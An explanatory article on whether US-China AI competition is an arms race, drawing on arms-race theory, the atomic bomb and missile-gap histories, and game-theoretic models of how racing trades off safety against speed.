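# Whether AI competition between great powers is an arms race, and how it should be weighed against safety

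## What an arms race is and what the great powers compete for in AI

Great-power competition in artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort by states, chiefly the United States and China, and companies based in them to build more capable AI than their rivals and get more use out of it. Officials often call it a race. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and US interior secretary Doug Burgum has said that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The think tank Brookings played his remark at the start of its podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026).

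Much of AI policy depends on whether the competition is an arms race. In an arms race, a country that slows down to test its systems may hand an advantage to an enemy. Governments in a looser rivalry have more room to guard against catastrophic risk, which is the chance that AI causes mass death or lasting harm to humanity through misuse, war or loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Even an arms race would not rule out restraint, since states have ended some arms races by treaty. Scholars were debating what counts as an arms race long before anyone applied the term to AI, and their definitions are stricter than everyday use.

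### Arming against a rival

In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) defined an arms race as a progressive, competitive build-up of arms in peacetime by two states or coalitions, caused by conflicting aims or mutual fear. This excludes many build-ups, since a government may buy weapons to support an industry, or because it thinks it needs a certain force whatever other states do. Huntington's example is the US Navy, which expanded in the 1880s and 1890s with no apparent connection to any other fleet. He listed thirteen arms races from 1840 onwards, and thought war was more likely when a race was short and when the sides competed more on the number of weapons than on their quality.

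Huntington also thought arms races were a fairly modern form of rivalry. Under mercantilism, states accumulated gold and silver that they could later turn into armies. In the eighteenth century they wanted territory, because more land meant more people and therefore more soldiers. He called the mercantilist hoarding equivalent in some respects to the later arms race, which is a weaker claim than calling it an arms race. A contest to accumulate data centres and skilled researchers, expecting to turn them into military strength if needed, looks much like the hoarding of gold.

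In *The Arms Race Phenomenon*, the strategist Colin Gray (1971) notes that the parties to an arms race need not be states. The Ulster and Irish Volunteers, for example, were rival militias that armed against each other between 1910 and 1914. He also notes that it is very hard in practice to separate arming for foreign reasons from arming for domestic ones. A rival usually cannot safely ignore a build-up just because it believes the motive is domestic. Both points matter for AI because private companies do most of the building, largely for profit.

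Barry Buzan reserved the term "arms race" for an extreme case. He used "arms dynamic" for all the pressures that lead states to acquire and change their forces, and placed routine upkeep at one end of a scale and arms racing at the other. Andrew Tan, in *The Arms Race in Asia* (2013), summarises Buzan's three explanations of what drives this dynamic: action and reaction between rivals, domestic structure, and a "technological imperative", under which states keep modernising for fear that somebody else will get the new technology first. Buzan's early work relied heavily on technology, an emphasis he and Eric Herring tried to correct in *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (1998). He also warned that upkeep and racing become hard to tell apart when innovation is fast. This applies directly to AI, where speed alone is poor evidence of a race.

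Based on this literature, an arms race can be defined as a rivalry in which each side builds up military power unusually fast, largely in response to the other.

### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack. Robert Jervis gave the standard explanation in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, pointed out that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German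 fleet was directed against Britain, but he thought British leaders overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

Jervis used two games to work out when states can escape the security dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by arming whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither armed. If they play only once, neither has a reason to hold back. In the Stag Hunt, or assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and to arm otherwise. The obstacle is doubt, because a hunter who suspects that his companions will run off after a rabbit does better to chase one himself. Information and reassurance can therefore lead both sides to hold back in an assurance game, while a one-off prisoner's dilemma needs something that changes the payoffs, such as penalties.

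Jervis argues that the security dilemma is driven most strongly by the fear of being exploited, meaning the harm a state would suffer if it held back while the other side armed. States that could survive being cheated can wait and see. American officials disagreed on this point when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country was secure enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. Much of the argument about AI is likewise about whether a country could withstand a rival's lead.

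Jervis also found a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three outcomes (only Britain builds, only Russia builds, both build) and favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would build.

### Richardson's equations

The best-known mathematical model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began working on the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. It consists of two equations:

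dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b represent fatigue and expense, which slow each side's buildup more as its own arsenal grows. The terms g and h represent grievances, and are positive when a side is dissatisfied with its situation and negative when it is content.

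The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show that arms settle at a fixed level if fatigue outweighs reaction (ab > kl). For the first side, that level is (bg + kh)/(ab − kl). If reaction outweighs fatigue (kl > ab), arms grow without limit.

For example, two identical states might start with no arms, with a, b, g and h all equal to 1. If their reaction is mild, with k = l = 0.5, the formula gives 1.5/0.75 = 2. At that level, each side's reaction adds 1 and its grievance adds 1, while fatigue takes away 2, so both arsenals stay constant. If k and l are 1.2 instead, the formula gives −5, but the arsenals never approach that level. At any shared level x, each side's arms grow at a rate of 0.2x + 1, which is always positive and increases with x.

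| Time | Arms of each side, k = l = 0.5 | Arms of each side, k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 268 |

Two states can race even if neither has a grievance against the other. If k and l stay at 1.2 but both states are content, with g = h = −1, they both disarm when each side's arms start below 5 and both race when they start above 5. This is an algebraic version of the security dilemma, and Richardson suspected that people often mistake defensiveness for aggression.

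Richardson tested his model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, whose total rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He found a very close fit, but to only four data points. Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains that this supports the model less than it seems to, because domestic pressures in each country, or a third country that both were arming against, could produce the same exponential growth without either reacting to the other. Most surveys find limited statistical evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to follow them from 1962, but the pattern broke down after 1997.

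Richardson called this sort of model a "caricature" in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), and elsewhere he wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". For AI, they are mainly useful as a reminder to check whether each country is reacting to the other, because two countries' spending can rise together for years without either one doing so.

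### Four contests under one name

"The AI race" may mean any of four things. Kyle Chan of Brookings makes a related point in *China is running multiple AI races*, and *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counts five.

Competition in military AI is the closest to a literal arms race. Armed forces buy this AI for weapons, intelligence and planning operations. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has said that "speed wins" in this contest.

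A second contest is among companies to build the best commercial models. The most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time are called frontier models. The competitors are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. They compete for customers and revenue, and the lead changes often.

The great powers also compete to spread AI through the economy, into factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. According to Chan, this is the Chinese government's main interest. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared with Chan on the Brookings podcast, thought national power would come more from this spread than from models' test scores. Cheap electricity and cheap models may matter as much for it as having the best model.

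The fourth contest is to be first to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used the word for AI in general.) This is the only one of the four contests with anything like a finish line. Many writers put that line a little earlier, at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly any mental task a person can. The winner is supposed to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

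Colin Kahl argues in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, that a country can lead in one field of AI and trail in another. He also argues that the United States and China are following different paths, and that an edge in one field does not automatically carry over to the next.

The competitors include both companies and states. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Chan attributes American spending on data centres, which he expected to reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027, to the labs' race against one another. This complicates any claim that the spending is a response to China. Other states also invest in AI, but Edelman reported that the Europeans he heard at the Munich Security Conference were anxious about having to depend on American suppliers and saw Chinese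 ones as a worrying alternative.

The debate concerns the United States and China partly because they have the strongest AI industries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranks the United States first and China second, and Edelman noted that estimates of the gap range from three to eighteen months. Beliefs about AGI also contributed to this focus. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how, after ChatGPT's release in 2022, some US policymakers came to believe that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. For those who believe this, the only other country that matters is the one in second place.

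### Is "arms race" the right phrase?

Justin Sherman, then a cybersecurity policy fellow at the think tank New America, set out the early case against the term "arms race" in *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019). He accepted that AI would strengthen states but objected that the phrase suggests two isolated national programmes and a single winner. Chinese companies had invested billions of dollars in American AI firms, American companies relied on Chinese manufacturing, and researchers on both sides published together. Better AI for predicting cancer could benefit patients in both countries. HSToday reported that he also objected to "AI" as a catch-all for very different technologies.

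Later that year Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, a commentary republished by the Carnegie Endowment, asked what the racers were racing towards. They described machine learning as a toolbox, used for everything from recognising images to composing symphonies, and could not see what "winning" at a toolbox would mean. James Lewis of CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, has added that AI is harder to measure than battleships or missiles, which anyone could count. There are so many possible measures of AI, and so little agreement on them, that people can support almost any story by choosing carefully among them.

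Some of these views are now out of date. Pascal and Hwang expected AI to bring only incremental improvements to existing military systems for the foreseeable future, but Russia and Ukraine now both use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. US export controls, which legally limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines abroad, have cut some of the ties Sherman described, but other ties have replaced them. Edelman says some American companies are uneasy about running Chinese models but do so because they cost about a twentieth as much.

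The toolbox argument is also weaker than it seems. Railways were a general-purpose technology, yet British planners in 1903 still weighed a line to Seistan as a move against Russia. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States, China and others are investing heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify a state's power. Bill Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, sees similarities to both the nuclear arms race and the space race in the contest's urgency and stakes. These writers have a fair point about why governments care about AI, but it doesn't establish that each government is reacting to the other, or that one of them can win.

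In January 2026, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published two articles with opposing views on winning the AI race. In *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen wrote that the answer depends on whether AI will be a "super weapon" that eclipses even nuclear arms, and whether the United States and China are in an existential struggle like the Second World War or a long contest for advantage like the Cold War. He quoted the writer Dan Wang, who doubts that any advantage would be decisive, because Chinese labs are close behind American ones. Wang argued that the United States could not keep a monopoly on superintelligence, just as it could not keep one on the atomic bomb, unless the first superintelligence decided the contest immediately.

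Three weeks later *Nuclear fallacy* took the opposite view. It argues that AGI would give the winner so large a first-mover advantage that nuclear-style deterrence would fail. Because only the winner gets this advantage while everyone shares the risk of extinction, both governments race even though they know the technology is unsafe. The article calls this situation the "suicide region" and concludes that the rational move is to ignore the danger. That conclusion is too quick, because extinction would kill the winner as well. Ignoring the danger makes sense only for a government that thinks defeat is about as bad as extinction, or that extinction is very unlikely. The whole argument also depends on the winner's advantage lasting.

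The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, think a lead in AI would not last, because knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later, because competitors had learned which approach to pursue just from seeing that it worked. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, since those depend on factories and unwritten know-how. AI that improves itself, with each gain speeding up the next, could prove them wrong, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit this effect. Much of the disagreement about racing depends on whether one believes that forecast.

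### Four tests

These disputes yield four questions to put to any particular case.

1. Does each side respond to the other? Parallel growth is not enough, for the reasons Smith gives. Better evidence would be a decision that one government or company took because of something its rival did, and would probably not have taken otherwise.
2. Is the purpose military? Selling chatbots fails this test and buying autonomous weapons passes it. Much of AI sits between the two, as gold did for the mercantilists, and then it matters who is paying and what they intend to do with the result.
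3. Does the first to arrive win a lasting prize? This depends on how long a lead holds and on what its owner could do in the meantime. A few months' head start may be worth little in selling software and a great deal if AI can rapidly improve itself.
4. Is speed bought with safety? Hegseth has answered for the Pentagon, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI whose goals do not quite match those of its users. Elsewhere the evidence is harder to read, because, as Arbel and Tokson point out, a race can put real pressure on a company or merely give it an alibi for cutting corners it would have cut anyway.

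Whether "arms race" is accurate depends on the tests for response and military purpose. A rivalry that fails both tests can still be dangerous. For example, two companies selling office software could each skip safety checks to launch first.

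## The wartime atomic bomb project and the missile gap

A country can race against a rival that is hardly competing, as the United States did twice in the mid-twentieth century. It built the atomic bomb because it feared Germany would build one, and it later hurried to close a Soviet lead in long-range missiles, though no such lead existed. Both times, the enemy was doing far less than American officials thought. The bomb project has also become a model for AI policy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a US congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

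### The German bomb

Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and other scientists who pressed for an American bomb feared that Hitler would get one first. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), dates the peak of this fear to mid-1942. That June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own, which also helped him argue for speeding up his own work.

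In the same month, Germany decided against a crash programme. Its armaments minister, Albert Speer, and its nuclear physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the materials and workers for other weapons. German scientists understood the possibilities as well as the Americans did, but they thought a bomb would be harder to build and that anyone else was very unlikely to succeed. They continued small-scale research on reactors.

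The Allies found this out gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, had concluded that the German project was making no progress toward a bomb. The British could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely. But he would not accept this as final while there were still reports that Germany had enough raw material.

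The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers, followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out what Germany had built. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from captured documents, laboratory inspections, interviews and tests of river water for radioactivity that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials. Almost nothing short of occupying Germany could have met his standard of proof and ended the race. Wellerstein adds that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, because even a small chance of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

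The project had begun as a way to deter a German bomb, but by then its purpose was to make a weapon for use against Japan, which had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 memoir, recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies.

Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left the project on Christmas Eve 1944 and appears to have been the only scientist to quit over the news about Germany. Groves's remark had shocked him, but he later told a correspondent, who described their exchange in The New York Review of Books, that he left because of the Alsos findings. Some of his colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their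 careers. Rotblat thought most had no moral qualms and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

### The risk of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Compton also had to consider whether an American bomb might end life on Earth. The physicist Edward Teller had suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that could spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton telling the novelist Pearl Buck years later that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. By Buck's account, he wanted all work on the bomb to stop if there was even the slightest chance of this.

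Hans Bethe, another of the project's physicists, dismissed the idea immediately, and calculations supported him. A reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses. Fusing nitrogen produces energy, but hot electrons radiate it away, and most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent. Three of the project's scientists set out the argument in a 1946 report. When unsure of a quantity, they assumed the most dangerous plausible value, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank at extremely high temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could produce those.

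The scientists wrote this report in 1946, a year after the first nuclear test in July 1945. Teller acknowledged in October 1945 that their earlier calculations had extrapolated further from known facts, and that the risk had therefore been greater at the first test. Even in the 1946 report, the scientists called for further work because the argument was complex and experimental evidence was scarce. They gave no probability of disaster, and the often-repeated figure of three chances in a million comes from later retellings.

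There is no sign that fear of Germany changed the scientists' answer about whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Compton, by his own later account, would have given up the race to avoid that risk. However, the people judging the danger also wanted to build the bomb, and they worked in secret. Their calculations also gave a clear result, so nobody had to decide how much risk of extinction was worth taking to beat Hitler. Loss of control of AI is a harder case because nobody has a comparable calculation that shows it is safe even under worst-case assumptions at each step.

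### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets were ahead and would soon have far more missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by claiming in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs.

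American intelligence agencies based their estimates of Soviet missile forces on little more than a few test flights and rough guesses about factory capacity. John and Joan Bird report in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study published by the CIA, that the agencies' 1960 forecasts differed widely. The agencies sharply revised their figures in a September 1961 estimate, which appears in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

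| Source | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 forecast | about 200 |
| CIA, 1960 forecast | between the Air Force figure and the Army and Navy figure |
| Army and Navy, 1960 forecast | about 50 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |

The true figure may have been lower still. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser to the US government, remembered the September estimate as "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones, but the document gives the range of 10 to 25. It also includes the possibility that the Soviets could fire from only a few launchers. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so around 1958 Soviet leaders apparently chose to build only a few and wait for a better model.

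The error helped several groups. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile threat, gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Opposition politicians used leaked estimates to attack President Eisenhower, and Khrushchev looked stronger than he was during the Berlin crisis. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the intelligence estimates contributed to the scare but did not cause it, and attributes it instead to how Soviet rocketry impressed analysts, politicians and the public. The CIA had a reason to play down its part. British analysts estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately from very similar, perhaps identical, raw intelligence.

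To correct the error, the Americans had to show that missiles were absent from a very large country. Their U-2 spy planes photographed the Soviet test ranges but missed most of the places where the Soviets might have deployed missiles. Eisenhower suspended the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because he hoped for an arms control agreement. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights combined. Over the following year, analysts found that many suspected missile sites were something else or were still in early construction. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing.

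By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. That convinced all of them except the Air Force to lower their estimates. The Air Force still put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers and expected 250 by mid-1963, while the others expected 75 to 125.

The missile gap was a mistake about weapons that could reach the United States, but Soviet missiles were still a serious threat to America's allies. The same estimate put the number of launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe, and the new photographs largely confirmed the earlier figures.

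### Belfield and Ruhl's warning

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl use these two episodes to warn against such claims, including those about AI. They argue that the United States rushed when it did not need to and brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. The Manhattan Project took up 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944 and gave the Soviets secrets to steal. The rush to build ICBMs brought forward the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to warning of an attack.

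Belfield and Ruhl think a sprint is sometimes justified. In their view, American scientists were "surely right" to push for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. They advise collecting better intelligence about what rivals can do and intend to do, and assessing it without being swayed by alarmists. They expect this to be especially hard for AI. They cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who thinks a country could fairly easily fake an advance in AI and lead its rivals to spend heavily on copying something that may not be achievable.

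Two cases cannot show how often claims of a race are wrong, particularly when Belfield and Ruhl chose them because the claims were wrong. Their reassurance about China is also dated. In 2022 they could point to American dominance in chips, research and talent, but Chinese labs are now close behind. Their advice about intelligence holds up better, though it can be expensive to follow. The Americans needed a new kind of satellite as well as careful reasoning to dispel the belief in a missile gap.

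In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that much of today's lobbying for an AI race comes from technology companies. They compare it to past cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats because they stood to benefit. As with the Air Force in 1960, such an interest is a reason to check a claim, but it does not show that the claim is false, nor does it settle what China's aims are.

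### Whether arms races lead to war

Researchers have tried to measure whether arms races make war more likely. In 1979 Michael Wallace reported that 23 of 28 disputes between states in an arms race had escalated to war, compared with 3 of 71 other disputes. Critics objected that he had split the world wars into many separate wars between pairs of states. Paul Diehl dealt with this problem and measured military build-ups differently. In 1983 he found that only a quarter of disputes following a mutual build-up led to war, and that most wars did not follow one.

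Both studies looked only at states that were already in a dispute, so they could not show whether arms races start disputes or deter them. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem in 2005 by starting with a list of rival states, whether or not they had fought. They found that rivals in an arms race were more likely to have military disputes and to go to war. Katzke and Futerman cite this study when they argue that arms races can cause conflict. They suggest that a state that cannot keep up may try to disrupt its rival's programme before falling too far behind.

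The statistics do not prove that this happens. States also arm because they expect a war, in which case the build-up is a symptom of the danger. In 2011, Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that the link between arms races and war depends heavily on the history of the rivalry. Long-standing enemies are more likely both to race and to fight, so it is hard to separate the effect of the race from that of the rivalry. The evidence is even weaker for nuclear powers, because so few pairs of them have raced.

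### Real rivals

The 1930s are the standard example of an arms build-up that was a symptom of conflict rather than its cause. German rearmament led to what CEPA calls "last-minute arms buildups" in Britain and the United States. British rearmament did not cause the war that followed, and many historians think Britain should have started rearming sooner. A government that dismisses a real threat can be as wrong as one that invents a threat, and may do much more harm.

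The Soviet bomb project was also real. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals. He guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb and urged Stalin to build one. Stalin approved a small programme during the war, made it a crash effort after the United States bombed Hiroshima, and had a working bomb by August 1949. Spies inside the Manhattan Project helped, but historians commonly estimate that they saved the Soviets only a year or two. If the United States had stopped work in late 1944, when Rotblat left, Stalin might eventually have been the only leader with nuclear weapons.

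The United States built the atomic bomb first, but its monopoly lasted only four years, and it did not use that monopoly to stop the Soviet project. Rendall and colleagues list being overtaken by a rival among the familiar dangers of arms races.

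## The 2013 model of an AI race in which speed costs safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team must decide how much risk of disaster to accept in order to win. Many later models of AI competition build on this short technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It is best known for finding that a race is more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead, and that teams may take bigger risks when they know more about one another.

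### The rules of the race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that it avoids a disaster that would ruin every team. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20%.

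A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies the model to states and gives two reasons why enmity might be high. The states may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing the race would threaten the loser's security. In the second case, a state could have high enmity towards a country it has no quarrel with.

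Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. As in the prisoner's dilemma, all the teams might prefer a safer race, yet any team that added precautions alone would do worse.

### How the lead and enmity set the risk

In the simplest case there are two teams, and each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s. To overtake it, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of avoiding disaster. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower is indifferent when

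s − Δ = (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s = Δ/e. If the leader took more precautions than this, the follower would gain by overtaking. If it took fewer, it would add to the risk without improving its chance of winning. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and Emery-Xu and colleagues derive it again as a special case of their own model.

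With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. The follower would then get the same payoff from overtaking (0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3) as from losing (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3), so it has no reason to reduce safety further.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Risk at e = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5 | Risk at e = 0.25 |
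|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The top row is hard to believe. It implies that two equally capable teams will abandon all precautions even if they barely care which of them wins. This happens because even the smallest difference in score decides the race, so each team keeps cutting precautions a little further than the other until none are left.

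The model expresses a lead as a fraction of the extra work needed for complete safety. If that work would take ten months, a lead of 0.3 is three months. Nobody knows how long it would take to make a very powerful AI safe, so estimates of the American lead over China in months are of little use in judging how cautious the leader can be without falling behind.

Reducing enmity always helps in this model, and sharing the prize is one way to do it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added to the model a commitment by the winner to donate part of its profits. If the winner gave half to causes that every team valued as much as its own winnings, safety would improve as much as if enmity were halved. In the example above, the risk would fall from 70% to 40%. Companies could make this promise more easily than governments, since military superiority is much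 harder to share than money.

### More teams and more information

To work out the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues give each team a random capability between 0 and µ. The higher µ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team can gain by skimping on safety. Raising µ always lowers the risk. They compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when µ is 2.

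| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its position is cautious, because it cannot tell whether cutting a few precautions would change the result, but it would bear the extra risk whenever it won. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to take risks. If everyone's capability is public, even a very strong team cuts precautions when another is close behind.

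Public knowledge of teams' capabilities is usually more dangerous than private knowledge when µ is high. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. If capabilities are public, the leading team takes large risks when the second team is close behind, which happens more often than every team being weak.

The paper's conclusion that more information increases the danger is broader than its formulas support. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public knowledge, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when µ and enmity are both low. For two teams with µ and enmity both at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

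Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the teams are less likely to all be weak.

### Races that luck can decide

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the side with the lower score win by luck, and use a parameter m, which they call decisiveness, to set how much the score matters. A state that leads by d points wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)). If m is 0, the race is a coin toss, and as m approaches infinity, the model approaches the 2013 one.

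This removes the strange result for equal teams. If two equally capable states know each other's capabilities and enmity is 1, the equations give a safety level of 2/m, or complete safety when m is 2 or less.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a score 0.3 ahead | Risk between equal states, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 0% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% |
| 10 | 95% | 80% |
| Unlimited (2013 model) | 100% | 100% |

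Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, it is more dangerous only when m is above about 6, the level at which a state with a score 0.3 ahead wins 86% of the time. When m is lower, states that can see they are far apart compete less, and states that are close together gain less by cutting corners. The advice to keep capabilities secret therefore applies only to races in which a small lead is very likely to win.

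Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as the route to the technology becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast roughly how long a bomb would take to build, and they spent heavily and in secret. This history fits the model's account of effort and secrecy. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the fear of Germany does not seem to have changed the calculations of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

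They also use the missile gap as an example, arguing that the Soviets might have prevented the American rush by showing convincingly what they had. They also discuss the space race, South Africa's secret bomb programme and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. With only one case for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information, the examples illustrate the model but don't test it.

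In another version of the model, the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. This raises the risk, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution and the weaker state tends to be more reckless. AI is closer to this version than to the original, since a company can release a dangerous system without being in first place.

### Desperate laggards and safety research that backfires

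A larger lead always makes the two-team race safer in the 2013 model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a larger lead does not always make a race safer when states can wait. In its model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk.

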